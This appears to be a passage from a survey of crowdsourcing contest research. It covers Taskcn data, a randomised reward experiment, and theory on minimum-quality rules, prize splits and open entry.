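Each additional entrant costs the client more than the last. Raising the reward from 100 to 200 yuan adds 0.7 entrants, but a client already offering 1,000 yuan would have to offer 2,000 to get the same increase. Larger rewards also attract the most skilled workers, so the client gains more than just the extra entrants.

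The threshold depends on the number of workers per contest. As long as every contest attracts someone, adding one worker per contest divides the threshold by e, or about 2.7. A percentage fee lowers every reward and the threshold in the same proportion, so it doesn't change how many workers enter each contest. In the model, Taskcn's 20% fee makes every entry 20% worse, because workers compete for smaller rewards. This assumes that workers can't take their work elsewhere.

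Deng and colleagues used their general version to ask how a client should divide a fixed budget when other clients compete for the same workers. A client who cares about total effort or the best entry should offer a single prize, whatever other clients do. Most Taskcn clients offered a single prize. A client who wants as many entrants as possible above some level of skill should instead pay equal prizes to the top few, because a worker who only just reaches that level may have little chance of coming first.

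They also found that it makes no difference on average whether workers learn how many rivals they have after choosing a contest but before starting work. Taskcn, however, showed a running count of registrations and entries for each task, which workers could check before choosing.

### Comparing the model with Taskcn's data

DiPalantino and Vojnovic compared their model with Taskcn data from 2008. Entries rose with the reward, but faster than the model predicts. The fit improved when they counted only users who had made many submissions.

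The size of the crowds helps explain the first result. *Individual and Collective User Behavior in Crowdsourcing Services* (DiPalantino, Karagiannis and Vojnovic, 2011), a later and larger study, covers about 17,000 tasks posted over four years, with 1.7 million entries.

| Category | Tasks | Median reward (yuan) | Average entries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 8,875 | 240 | 49 |
| Writing | 3,564 | 120 | 296 |
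| Services | 2,219 | 80 | 75 |
| Website | 1,416 | 200 | 15 |
| Programming | 824 | 80 | 8 |
| Multimedia | 101 | 80 | 19 |

The average design task drew 49 entries. In the model, doubling its reward would raise that to 49.7, and multiplying the reward by ten would raise entries by only 5%. With so many workers per contest, the threshold reward would be practically zero, and most workers would expect to earn almost nothing from any contest. They still enter in the model because it leaves out the effort of reading a brief or uploading a file. On a real site, that effort would keep many people away from contests with small rewards, so entries would rise faster with the reward than the model's logarithmic formula predicts.

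Experienced users may fit the model better because they have learned to weigh a reward against the number of rivals, as the model assumes. But people who stay on the site also differ from those who leave, so they may have chosen this way from the start. Part of the improvement could also arise because experienced users submit only a small share of entries. Suppose doubling the reward brings 14 more entries, and one in twenty of them comes from experienced users. Counting only experienced users would then give an increase of 0.7, the predicted amount, even if they chose contests in the same way as everyone else.

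A logarithmic curve is also weak evidence for this model, because many other explanations predict that entries rise with the reward at a diminishing rate. A simple one is that some workers never look at small tasks and the number of people online is limited.

Another problem with any comparison of this kind is that clients choose their rewards and tend to pay more for harder tasks, which put people off. In the table, website tasks pay more than writing tasks but draw a twentieth as many entries. Many writing tasks ask only for a slogan, while building a website takes special skills, so the gap is not evidence that high pay drives workers away.

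The same problem exists within a category. Yang and colleagues asked two professional designers to rate 157 design tasks without seeing the rewards. Tasks that needed more skill paid more, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The two designers agreed only moderately, so the true relation is probably stronger. But tasks that took longer paid less. Some clients wanted a simple logo from a very good designer, while others wanted a lot of work for a tiny reward.

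Difficulty also seems to have kept some users from finishing tasks. A task's reward was strongly correlated with the number of people who viewed it (0.64) and less strongly with the number who submitted something (0.43). When the reward was higher, a larger share of registered users tended to give up. Yang and colleagues suggest that these users signed up for the money and then found the task too difficult.

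If difficulty were the only thing that varied with the reward, the effect of a higher reward on the number of entrants would look smaller in the data than it is. Other differences could make it look larger. For example, a well-known company might pay more and also attract people who want its name in their portfolio. Separating these effects requires an experiment that varies the reward for otherwise similar tasks, which is why Liu and colleagues ran one.

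### Do workers keep to their own level?

In the model, each worker has a minimum acceptable reward, which is higher for more skilled workers. On a large site, workers choose almost evenly among all the contests that pay more than their minimum. DiPalantino and colleagues looked for this pattern in the full histories of about 7,000 Taskcn workers and sorted the workers' entries into ten reward ranges.

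Workers did concentrate on particular reward ranges. Half of them made more than 40% of their entries in their favourite range, and over 10% never left it. The median worker made 30% of their entries above their favourite range and 10% below it. Workers' favourite ranges varied from a few tens of yuan to more than a thousand.

DiPalantino and colleagues take this as evidence that workers sort themselves by skill, and suggest that a site could estimate a worker's skill from the rewards they go for. Workers' avoidance of lower rewards fits the model well. The evidence that they sort by skill is less direct, because the data contain no separate measure of skill. The site also let users filter tasks by reward, for instance to those paying 500 yuan or more, and a worker who always used the same filter would show the same concentration.

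### What workers learn from experience

If the site is in equilibrium, a worker who moves to less crowded contests wins more often, but their expected prize stays the same because those contests pay less. In the example with three workers, someone with skill 0.25 is four times as likely to win the less crowded contest, which pays a quarter as much.

Yang and colleagues found that as users gained experience, they did move to less crowded tasks and to tasks with slightly higher rewards per winner. The number of competitors predicted whether an entrant won better than any other single factor, including the entrant's past record, so these changes should have helped. Yet among users who had made between 8 and 25 attempts, neither the share of wins nor the money earned went up. In design tasks, both fell slightly.

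One likely reason is that experienced users tended to compete against each other, since they favoured tasks that needed more skill and less time. A task with 50 strong entrants can be harder to win than one with 200 beginners.

A small group of 231 users won five or more times each, and together they took about 20% of all wins. They chose less crowded tasks from their first attempt onwards, and their wins came closer together as they went on. Users who had won at least once submitted later on average, 62% of the way through the task period compared with 50% for the others. If entries were hidden, waiting gave them no information about rivals' work, so they may have spent longer on their own. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether the repeat winners were learning or whether clients had begun to favour people with a reputation.

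DiPalantino and colleagues used longer user histories and found that workers did improve with experience. Over the first hundred submissions, a typical worker's chance of winning roughly doubled, and so did the reward they competed for. Average earnings per submission stayed flat for the first few attempts, then more than doubled within a few tens. They argue that the 2008 study did not find this improvement because it covered only the early part of each user's history.

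In the longer histories, only people who made a hundred submissions count toward the average for the hundredth, and unsuccessful workers are more likely to have quit by then. Yang and colleagues found that users who won on their first attempt were 19% less likely to stop after each later attempt. Average success would therefore rise with the number of submissions even if no individual improved. The 2008 study largely avoided this problem by following groups of users who had made the same number of attempts, but it could not follow them for as long. Both findings could be right if workers improve only after several dozen attempts, but the published averages do not show that they improve at all.

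The work paid most people badly in either case. Workers in the 2011 study won 2.4% of the time on average, and the median worker never won. Among those who had made at least 50 submissions, the median worker earned about 100 yuan a month, and one in ten of them earned more than 800 yuan. The average monthly income in China was then 2,436 yuan.

### Recommending contests to workers

If workers choose badly on their own, a site could suggest where they should compete. Yang and colleagues proposed guiding users to less popular tasks or to ones that match their past work. But a recommendation changes the contest, because a less popular task gains competitors when the site sends many workers to it.

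Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, treat this as a problem of assigning all the workers to contests jointly. They use Tullock contests, where the highest effort doesn't always win. The goal is to maximize total effort while keeping regret low. They define regret as how much more a worker could have gained by entering a different contest, given where everyone else went.

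Sometimes the two aims coincide. Suppose six equally able workers choose among three contests, each with a prize of 100, and a worker's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort in that contest. Two workers in the same contest put in effort worth 50 between them, so three pairs put in 150. If four workers enter one contest and the other two each enter a contest alone, the four put in 75 between them and the other two put in nothing. Any of the four would gain by moving to another contest, so self-interest leads workers towards the even split that the site prefers. Thach and colleagues proved that when workers are identical and at least twice as numerous as the contests, every equilibrium produces the most total effort possible.

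When workers differ, the best placement is hard to compute. The paper's method places workers one at a time, each in the contest that suits them best given who is already there. The result depends on the order, so the method needs a rule for scoring workers to decide who goes first. If each worker values all contests equally and enters only one, and effort is equally effective and equally burdensome for everyone, then placing workers in order from the highest value to the lowest ensures that no worker regrets their placement.

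For more varied workers, they had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write the scoring rule as a short program. A search procedure tested each program on 50 small simulated sites, kept the best ones and had the model combine or modify them. The search penalized programs that often left some worker with high regret. The next table shows results on 1,000 new simulated sites of each size, where workers differed in what they valued, how effective their effort was and their cost of effort. In the repeated-switching method, workers take turns moving to the contest they prefer.

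| Method | Total effort, 10 workers | Largest regret, 10 workers | Total effort, 60 workers | Largest regret, 60 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated switching | 28.5 | 1.65 | 67.4 | 1.40 |
| One at a time, in list order | 25.0 | 1.88 | 72.5 | 1.78 |
| Generated rule with most effort | 33.7 | 2.23 | 73.4 | 1.01 |
| Generated rule with least regret | 32.9 | 1.58 | 72.3 | 0.72 |

(Each site had three contests and each worker entered one. The figures are medians across sites, and the largest regret is that of the worst-placed worker.)

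The generated rules did well even on sites six times as large as those used in the search. With 60 workers, though, they produced little more effort than placing people in list order, and their main advantage was lower regret. On simpler sites, where workers differed only in how much they valued each contest, repeated switching was better. With ten workers, it left no regret and produced total effort of 32.6, compared with 31.1 for the best generated rule.

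One of the generated rules also gives a bonus to workers who come earlier in the list, although their position is arbitrary. Renumbering the same workers could therefore change what the site recommends to them, which would be hard to justify to someone who lost out. Thach and colleagues point out this flaw, and an operator could find it too, because the rule is readable code.

All the workers in these tests were simulated and always followed the recommendation. Real workers may ignore it, and the Taskcn data suggest that many would leave after a few losses, whichever contests the site recommended. Thach and colleagues propose calibrating the simulations with data from a real platform and then testing the recommendations on people.

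## Randomly varied rewards on Taskcn

Clients on Taskcn tended to pay more for harder tasks, so the site's records alone cannot show the effect of a larger reward. In June 2009, Liu and colleagues posted 148 tasks of their own and randomly assigned each a reward of 100 yuan (about $15) or 300 yuan. The median reward for tasks of these kinds was 100 yuan, and only about one task in ten paid more than 300.

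### How the experiment worked

The 120 translation tasks involved translating Chinese personal statements and company introductions into English. The 28 programming tasks involved writing small scripts, such as one that tells a website's users how secure their password is. The researchers chose this kind of work because raters can judge it more objectively than a logo. They kept each task open for seven days, promised the whole reward to one winner and posted each task from a new client account, so users had no client reputation to go by.

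In 80 of the translation tasks, the researchers also posed as a user and submitted a good translation early on, written by a bilingual student and revised by a native English speaker. Liu and colleagues call this entry a soft reserve. Unlike an ordinary reserve, which rules out entries below a minimum quality, it only gives users who can't improve on it little reason to compete. In half of these tasks the entry came from an account with no wins, and in the other half from an account that had won about 400 yuan on the site. The researchers never picked this entry as the winner, but other users could not know that.

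Graduate students who did not know the hypotheses then rated the work. Three of them decided by majority vote whether each translation came from a machine. A translation counted as valid if it was neither a machine translation nor a copy of an earlier entry. Other raters, three per translation, scored the valid translations from 1 to 7.

### When later entrants can see earlier entries

Users could hide their entries, but did so for only 8% of the translations and 53% of the programs. A translation task was therefore close to a sequential all-pay auction, in which entrants arrive one at a time and see all earlier entries. Segev and Sela (2012), in *Multi-Stage Sequential All-Pay Auctions*, solved this game for entrants who know only their own skill. Liu and colleagues extended their solution to rewards of any size and added a reserve.

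The last entrant has a simple choice. In the model a tie goes to the later entrant, so the last one either matches the best entry so far or stays out. If the best entry has quality x and the reward is R, matching it costs someone with skill v an amount x/v, which is worth paying if v is at least x/R. An earlier entry of quality x therefore survives if the last entrant's skill is below x/R. With two entrants, the first one chooses x to maximise

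R · F(x/R) − x/v,

where F(t) is again the probability of having skill t or less.

Suppose F(t) = √t, so that low skill is common and high skill is rare. The first entrant's best choice is then x = Rv²/4. A first entrant with skill 0.8 submits work of quality 16 for a reward of 100 and 48 for a reward of 300. In either case, the second entrant needs a skill of at least 0.16 to match that quality. Tripling the reward triples the quality of the first entry but leaves the second entrant's chance of taking part at 60%.

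Liu and colleagues proved this for a family of skill distributions, and a similar result for contests with hidden entries. If there is no reserve, a larger reward should improve the entries but not change how likely anyone is to submit one.

The prediction changes if someone has planted an entry of quality 30. The first entrant then needs a skill of at least 0.55 to compete for a reward of 100, but only 0.32 for a reward of 300. The last entrant needs only 0.30 and 0.10 respectively, because nobody can overtake them. With a good early entry, a larger reward should therefore attract more people, but at any given reward, fewer people should enter than without it.

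Segev and Sela also found that more entrants can make the best entry worse. With the skill distribution above and a reward of 1, the best entry averages 0.050 with two entrants, 0.074 with three and 0.064 with four. Early entrants do less when more people can overtake them, and the last entrant never improves on the best earlier entry. For the same reason, a group of weaker contestants can produce a better best entry than a group of stronger ones. *Simultaneous versus sequential all-pay auctions* found that sequential contests in the laboratory became less efficient as the number of contestants grew.

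### More entries, most of them machine translations

In the experiment, 949 users submitted 3,671 translations and 82 users submitted 134 programs. The table shows the average number of entries per task.

| Type of task | All entries, 100 yuan | All entries, 300 yuan | Valid entries, 100 yuan | Valid entries, 300 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, no planted entry | 27 | 35 | 4 | 6 |
| Translation, planted entry | 25 | 35 | 3 | 6 |
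| Programming | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

After adjusting for the difficulty of the text and the posting date, Liu and colleagues estimate that the higher reward brought about ten more translations per task, of which only three were valid. The client paid 200 yuan more, or nearly 70 yuan for each additional valid translation.

Higher rewards drew more entries even in tasks without a planted entry, where the theory predicted no change. This result is weaker for valid translations alone (one-sided p = 0.094). Liu and colleagues suggest that real users are not indifferent to risk, although the model assumes they are. The model also fixes the number of people in each contest, whereas Taskcn's users could leave one task for a better-paid one. DiPalantino and Vojnovic's model allows for such moves, and its logarithmic formula predicts that tripling a reward brings 1.1 more entrants. The actual increase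 in valid translations was more than twice that.

Only 533 of the translations were valid. The other 3,138, or 85%, were machine translations or copies. Pasting a text into translation software takes almost no effort, so even a tiny chance of winning can make it worthwhile. A client who needs a translation may not be able to tell a good one from a bad one. The raters had little trouble telling them apart, giving machine translations about 2 points on average and valid ones about 5. That gap reflects the software of 2009, and a client today would find it much harder to tell who had done any work.

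The planted entry reduced the number of valid translations by about 1.3 per task but left the number of invalid ones unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest that theory should allow for both naive users, who submit computer-generated work whatever the competition, and sophisticated users, who look for tasks they can win.

Counting entries without checking whether they are valid can be very misleading. On Taskcn as a whole, the median translation task drew 42 entries and the median programming task drew six, although both paid 100 yuan. In the experiment, the two kinds of task received similar numbers of valid entries. Eight of the 120 translation tasks received no valid entries.

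### Better work or better workers

Valid translations scored 0.33 points higher on average when the reward was 300 yuan. The best translation in each task scored 0.29 points higher, but this estimate is only marginally significant. Programs also scored slightly higher on average (3.89 compared with 3.79), but with only 14 tasks at each reward, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

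A larger reward can improve the entries by leading the same person to do better work (an incentive effect) or by attracting more skilled people (a sorting effect). Liu and colleagues cite a study by Edward Lazear that found both effects when a large auto glass company began to pay its workers by results.

To separate the effect of harder work from the effect of better users entering, they compared each Taskcn user's entries with one another. Suppose one translator scores 5 on every task and enters one 100-yuan task and one 300-yuan task. A better translator scores 6 and enters only the 300-yuan task. The average score is then 5 at 100 yuan and 5.5 at 300 yuan, although nobody has worked harder for the extra money. Comparing the first translator's two entries correctly shows no difference. A regression can do this for all users at once by giving each user a separate baseline score.

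The table shows how much the higher reward and the planted entry changed the scores, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Entries compared | Higher reward | Planted entry |
|---|---|---|
| All valid translations, across users | +0.33 | −0.62 |
| All valid translations, same user | −0.03 | −0.61 |
| Best translations, across users | +0.29 | −0.53 |
| Best translations, same user | −0.03 | −0.51 |

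The benefit of the higher reward disappears when each user's translations are compared only with that user's other translations. The higher reward seems to have improved translations by attracting better translators, not by making the same translators try harder.

This test has limited precision. Only 43% of the users who submitted a valid translation took part in more than one task, and someone who entered at only one reward level provides no evidence of how they would respond to a higher one. Based on the standard error, the true effect on a given user probably lies between −0.29 and +0.23 points, so an incentive effect large enough to explain the whole gain is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. For the best translations, the range is about half a point in either direction.

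Liu and colleagues also used scores from the experiment to estimate the quality of each user who entered, and found that users in better-paid tasks were better on average. But for someone who submitted only one translation, the estimate is the score of that translation, so a good translator and an average one who tried hard can get the same estimate.

Users' records from before the experiment avoid this problem. Taskcn gave users one credit for every 100 yuan they won. For each task, Liu and colleagues took the median number of credits among users with valid translations. Without a planted entry, this median averaged 0.45 in the 300-yuan tasks and 0.05 in the 100-yuan tasks (one-sided p = 0.055). With a planted entry, the averages were 0.14 and 0.09, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are only weak evidence of sorting, because just 42 of the 949 translators had any credits.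 When the researchers measured experience in other ways, the difference was no longer significant.

Money could still motivate people even if the gain came entirely from sorting. In the earlier example with rewards of $400 and $100, workers who were willing to enter either contest did equally good work in both, because the larger reward came with stronger rivals. The same-user comparison relies on people who entered tasks at both rewards, and the model predicts no difference for them. They might still work less if every reward on the site fell. Translation may also leave little room for extra effort once someone has decided to do it properly.

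A single client benefits equally whether a better translation comes from more effort or a better translator, but the difference matters for the site as a whole, because a good translator who picks one task has less time for others. The 100-yuan and 300-yuan tasks were open at the same time, so the experiment shows how users chose between them. If every client tripled their reward, users would have no better-paid tasks to move to, and quality would improve only if users worked harder or the money attracted better translators to the site.

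### Why a good early entry lowered quality

In the sequential model, anyone who enters after seeing a good entry at least matches it. On Taskcn, however, later translations scored 0.62 points lower on average when a good planted entry was already visible. It made no significant difference whether the planted entry came from an unknown user or a past winner.

Liu and colleagues explain the drop mainly by sorting. They suggest that experienced users recognise that a good early entry will be hard to beat and go elsewhere, while less experienced users enter anyway. Users' past records give this some support. In the 300-yuan tasks, users with valid translations typically had fewer credits when there was a planted entry (one-sided p = 0.073), but there was no such difference in the 100-yuan tasks.

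Sorting can't be the main reason for the lower quality, however, because people who entered both kinds of task also did worse when a good translation was already there, by almost as much as the difference across users. They may have tried less hard because they saw little chance of winning. *Motives, Gender, and Experience* examines this reaction to much stronger opponents among programmers on TopCoder. The scoring may also have contributed, because raters scored the planted translations too, and other versions of the same text may have looked worse by comparison.

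*Incentives and Stars* (2022) provides separate evidence that strong early entrants discourage others. It used data from a graphic design site where contestants could see who else had entered. When top-ranked designers entered early, fewer new contestants joined, and those who did tended to have weaker records. Top-ranked designers also entered earlier than others when the prize was high relative to those in other available contests. A larger prize can therefore discourage some entrants indirectly, by attracting strong rivals sooner. However, the designers chose when to enter, so the contests they entered early may have differed in other ways.

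Among valid translations of similar difficulty on Taskcn, those by experienced users arrived about 0.7 days later than those by other users. Liu and colleagues note that this fits a model by Konrad and Leininger in which contestants can choose when to move and the one with the lowest costs moves late. Waiting lets a strong entrant see what they have to beat and gives rivals less time to respond. But users also took longer over harder texts, so some of the experienced users may have spent more time on their work.

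A client who receives a good entry early still has it, even if later ones are worse. The experiment's figures for later translations exclude the planted one, so they overstate the harm to a client who needs just one good translation. The client loses only if the early entry prevents someone from submitting a better one. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues suggest hiding both the entries and the users' experience. In *The Impact of Visibility in Innovation Tournaments*, Wooten and Ulrich report field experiments in which quality varied more when entrants could not see one another's work. More variation can help a client who uses only the best entry, because it makes very good entries more likely.

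### Experiments with other prizes

The Taskcn experiment used only two reward levels, so it cannot show whether entries and quality rise steadily between 100 and 300 yuan or keep rising as rewards grow. Rabinovitch, Segev and Fink (2023), in *Eyes on the Prize*, ran an experiment in which 731 active participants could choose among several online contests that differed only in their prizes. Neither participation nor effort rose steadily with the prize. The contest with the lowest prize was the most effective for the organisers, and raising either the lowest or the highest prize by 50% made them worse off.

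These findings contradict the idea that a larger reward brings more and better work, but they do not necessarily conflict with the Taskcn results. Taskcn's users ranged from people pasting in machine translations to skilled translators, so a client could gain a lot by attracting skilled entrants. If the participants in the later experiment were more alike, who entered would have mattered less. Participants could also enter more than one contest, so a change to one prize could affect how much effort they put into another.

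An organiser can also change when entrants earn the money instead of how much is on offer. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, studied contests with public leaderboards and repeated attempts. Such contests usually award all the prize money according to the final ranking. They proposed prizes that depend on what has happened in the contest so far, and found in a randomised trial that these can significantly improve the results. Such prizes might encourage people to keep working after a rival has taken the lead, which the translators on Taskcn had little reason to do.

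## Contests in which only the best entry is useful

In some contests, the organiser benefits only from the best entry. Chawla and colleagues give the example of the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for a 10% better film-recommendation algorithm. They asked how much quality such an organiser loses by running a contest instead of hiring someone, and which rules keep that loss small.

### How much of the effort ends up in the best entry

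When the highest entry takes the whole reward and entrants' skills are private and independent, the best entry provably accounts for, on average, at least half the total quality of all entries. This holds for any number of entrants and almost any distribution of skill.

The proof starts from revenue equivalence. An all-pay bid equals what the same person would pay on winning a second-price auction, multiplied by their chance of winning. Write g for that payment and q for the chance of winning, so that the entry has quality gq. The entry is the best one with probability q. On average it therefore adds gq² to the best entry and gq(1 − q) to the losing entries, a difference of

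gq(2q − 1).

The difference is positive for people who win more than half the time and negative for everyone else. If g were the same for everyone, the average over all skill levels would be 2/(2n − 1) − 1/n = 1/(n(2n − 1)), which is just above zero. But g actually rises with skill, which gives more weight to the people for whom the difference is positive, so the best entry contains at least as much quality as all the losing entries together.

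When skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the reward is 1, the average quality of the best entry is (n − 1)/(2n), and the average total quality of all entries is (n − 1)/(n + 1). The last two columns of the table show the most useful minimum quality to require and its effect.

| Entrants | Total quality | Best entry | Best entry's share | Best minimum | Best entry with that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
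| 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 75% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 67% | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 60% | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.450 | 55% | 0.091 | 0.455 |
| 20 | 0.905 | 0.475 | 52.5% | 0.048 | 0.476 |

The share falls towards one half as the field grows, so nobody could prove a stronger guarantee that covers every case.

A client who hires through an ordinary auction, where only the winner does any work, receives the whole total, which is 0.667 with five contractors, compared with 0.400 from a contest. The best possible auction would also set a reserve. Chawla and colleagues showed that a contest with a suitable minimum quality delivers at least half as much as that auction for most standard distributions of skill, and at least a quarter as much for any distribution.

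This comparison gives the auction an advantage by assuming that contractors can promise a certain quality and that the client can hold them to it. A bidder for Netflix's job could hardly have promised a 10% improvement before finding out whether one was possible.

### A minimum quality or one more entrant

Netflix's 10% requirement worked as a minimum quality, which keeps out weak entrants and makes the rest work a little harder. An organiser who wants only the best entry should set a higher minimum than one who wants the highest total quality across all entries, because it loses nothing when weaker entries drop out. With five entrants and evenly spread skills, the optimal minimum is 0.167 for the best entry and about 0.03 for the total.

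The drawback is that sometimes nobody reaches the minimum. In this example that happens with probability 1/(n + 1), or a third of the time with two entrants and a sixth of the time with five. The averages in the table count such a contest as zero, even though the organiser keeps the reward.

To choose the minimum, the organiser has to know how skilled the entrants are likely to be. Suppose it expects skills between 0 and 1 and sets a minimum of 0.167 for five entrants, but the skills actually range from 0 to 0.5. A third of the time nobody enters, and the best entry averages 0.2, the same as with no minimum. If skills only reach 0.25, the minimum cuts the average from 0.1 to 0.067.

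An organizer needs to know how skills are distributed to set the best minimum quality for entries, but not to recruit another entrant. When skills are evenly spread, adding one entrant improves the best entry by exactly as much as setting the best minimum does. The best entry has an average quality of 0.417 with five entrants and a minimum of 0.167, and the same average with six entrants and no minimum.

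An extra entrant raises total quality more than the best minimum does. Two entrants with the best minimum produce an average total of 0.417, while three without one produce 0.5. Bulow and Klemperer proved the general result for auction revenue in 1996. Chawla and colleagues used it to show that a contest with n entrants and no minimum produces a best entry at least (n − 1)/(2n) times as good as the best auction would deliver. This bound is 40% with five entrants and close to half with many.

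More elaborate rules add little in the examples Chawla and colleagues give. In one, an organiser with two equally promising entrants guarantees one of them victory for any entry above a certain quality. This improves the best entry from 0.396 to 0.397, and they remark that favouring one of two equals may be socially unacceptable. In another, most entrants have skills between 1 and 2, and a quarter have skills between 2 and 3. The best rule there rounds entries between 1.20 and 1.31 down to 1.20 and splits the reward if several tie for the lead. Strong entrants then have to reach 1.31 to beat those tied at 1.20.

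### One prize or several

The programming site TopCoder used to give two thirds of the prize money to the best submission and one third to the second best. Chawla and colleagues proved that, in their model, no fixed division of the prize money produces a better winning entry than giving it all to the winner. The table compares these two divisions for five entrants with evenly spread skills.

| Skill | Quality, one prize | Quality, two thirds and one third |
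|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| 0.7 | 0.134 | 0.150 |
| 0.9 | 0.472 | 0.341 |
| 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.467 |
| Average best entry | 0.400 | 0.289 |
| Average total | 0.667 | 0.556 |

A second prize encourages people with skill below 0.75, who have a better chance of coming second than first. It discourages the strongest entrants, because they lose less if they come second. The strongest entrants produce most of the quality, so total quality falls by 17% and the quality of the best entry falls by 28%.

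In 1902 Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between first and second place, and proposed a ratio of three to one without saying what the contest was for. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) considers how to divide prizes when the organiser wants the largest total effort. If the cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, or more slowly, a single prize is best whatever the distribution of skill. If each further unit of effort costs more than the last (convex costs), several prizes can be better.

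Convex costs change the answer because strong entrants are already working so hard that doing more is difficult. A bigger first prize gets little extra effort out of them, while weaker entrants can do more without much difficulty. Moldovanu and Sela mention that Avinash Dixit, who taught game theory, offered $20 to the student who kept clapping longest at the end of his course. They report that pain rises steeply with the length of clapping, and recommend several prizes.

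In their worked example, three entrants have costs that rise with the square of effort, and the same effort costs the most able half as much as the least able. Total effort is highest when the winner gets 63% of the prize money and the runner-up gets 37%. By their formulas, this split raises total effort by about 4% compared with a single prize. But it lowers the best entry by about 12%, and an organiser who could use only that entry would still do best with one prize. Advice to split the money usually assumes that the organiser values the losing entries too.

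Much of the later work also concerns total or average effort. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, studied contests with many participants and found that numerous prizes of different sizes are best when costs are convex, and a few top prizes are best when each further unit of effort costs less than the last. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) shows that, with convex costs and contestants who are at most moderately averse to losses, equal prizes for everyone except the last maximise expected effort.

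These results may not hold if contestants choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work, as a programmer does when choosing between a safe method and an experimental one. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, found that a single prize maximises expected effort in this case for many kinds of effort cost, including convex ones. The best division of the prize money may therefore depend as much on the task as on how tiring the work is.

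The best way to divide the prize money also depends on entrants' attitudes to risk. Archak and Sundararajan (2009), in *Optimal Design of Crowdsourcing Contests*, advise giving the whole budget to the winner if entrants are indifferent to risk, even when the organiser values several submissions. If entrants dislike risk enough, the organiser may do best to offer more prizes than it wants entries.

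An organiser may also want many adequate entries and gain nothing extra from an excellent one. *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2021) gives the example of a survey. It proves that if entries count only when they reach a set quality, and prizes depend only on rank, the organiser should give equal prizes to some number of top entrants. With five entrants whose skills are evenly spread and a required quality of 0.1, one prize brings 1.7 usable entries on average, two equal prizes bring 2.0 and three bring 1.8. With four, nobody reaches 0.1, because only the worst entrant wins nothing.

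In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026) considered a wider range of goals, including mixtures of average quality and the welfare of a recommender system's users. For each of them, the best scheme has equal prizes in the middle, possibly a larger one for the winner, and nothing for last place. The winner-takes-all contest is the special case in which the middle prizes are zero.

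### When luck or variety matters

More entrants can help or harm an organiser who wants only the best entry. In the lobbying game with equal firms, the highest bid falls on average as more firms compete. When skills are private and evenly spread, the best entry improves as more people enter, because a larger field is more likely to include someone very skilled.

Even with equally skilled entrants, a larger field brings more variety. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, point out that a research department would rather have 100 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 101 good ones. They had in mind sites such as InnoCentive, where companies posted scientific problems to 95,000 registered solvers and typically paid $10,000 to $50,000 for a solution. They distinguish three kinds of task:

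- *expertise-based projects*, such as adapting a known chemical process to a new factory, where quality depends on skill and effort
- *ideation projects*, such as designing a logo or a child-proof medicine container, where equally able entrants each submit one idea and cannot tell whether the client will like it
- *trial-and-error projects*, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, where entrants run experiments and submit their best result

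Earlier economists had advised organisers of research contests to limit entry, perhaps to two firms, because each firm tries less when it has more rivals. Terwiesch and Xu found the same drop in effort, but concluded that the benefit of getting more varied entries often outweighs it.

The effect is easiest to see in trial-and-error projects. Every experiment is equally likely to turn out best, so an entrant's chance of winning equals their share of all the experiments. The contest is a raffle in which each experiment buys one ticket, and each of n entrants runs

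A(n − 1)/(n²c)

experiments, where A is the reward and c the cost of one experiment. With a $10,000 reward and experiments that cost $100 each, two entrants run 25 each and ten entrants run nine each. The total rises from 50 to 90. It can never exceed 100, so most of the benefit comes from the first few extra entrants.

In an ideation project, extra entrants do not merely add to the total effort. Each one also brings another chance that the client will love an idea. Terwiesch and Xu assume that quality rises with the logarithm of effort, and that the client's taste adds a random amount drawn from a standard bell-shaped distribution with a longer upper tail. The expected best entry is then

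constant + θ ln(e) + μ ln(n),

where e is each entrant's effort, θ measures how much effort improves an idea and μ measures how widely the client's opinions vary. Effort is proportional to (n − 1)/n².

Suppose θ is 1 and μ is 2. If the field grows from two entrants to ten, each entrant's effort falls by 64%, which lowers expected quality by about 1.0. The wider choice of ideas raises it by about 3.2, so the client gains. A small field would be better if effort mattered much more than taste, but entrants in a large field would then spend more than they could expect to win, so some would drop out anyway.

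Terwiesch and Xu proved that in ideation and trial-and-error projects, an organiser who wants only the best entry should let anyone enter. The organiser should not charge an entry fee, even if it could keep the money, and might gain by paying part of the entrants' costs. If the organiser cares about the average entry instead, open entry is not the best choice for any of the three kinds of project.

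For expertise-based projects, whether an open contest is best depends on how widely skills vary compared with how much effort improves the work. Korpeoglu (2015) argues that earlier research overlooked a positive effect of extra entrants, and that open contests are the best choice more often than that research claimed. In Terwiesch and Xu's formula, every expert tries less as the number of entrants grows, whereas in the all-pay auction with evenly spread skills, the most skilled entrants try harder.

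None of these calculations includes the time the organiser spends reading entries. That omission matters more as entries become cheaper to produce.

### Shortlisting when anyone can submit

*When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that competition on the data-science site Kaggle and the freelance site Freelancer rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. Organisers could respond by letting only the most skilled applicants compete, which would save reading time. Liu, Li and colleagues found that this can also improve the winning entry.

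In one model, many people register, and the organiser ranks them by skill before anyone starts work. The organiser admits the top few and announces the skill of the best person it turned away, so the finalists know that all their rivals are above that level. The effort an entry requires rises in proportion to its quality, and the finalist with the best entry wins the whole reward.

As the number of registrants grows, the best number of finalists becomes two for any distribution of skill with an upper limit. The best entry is then 4/3 times as good as it would be if everyone competed.

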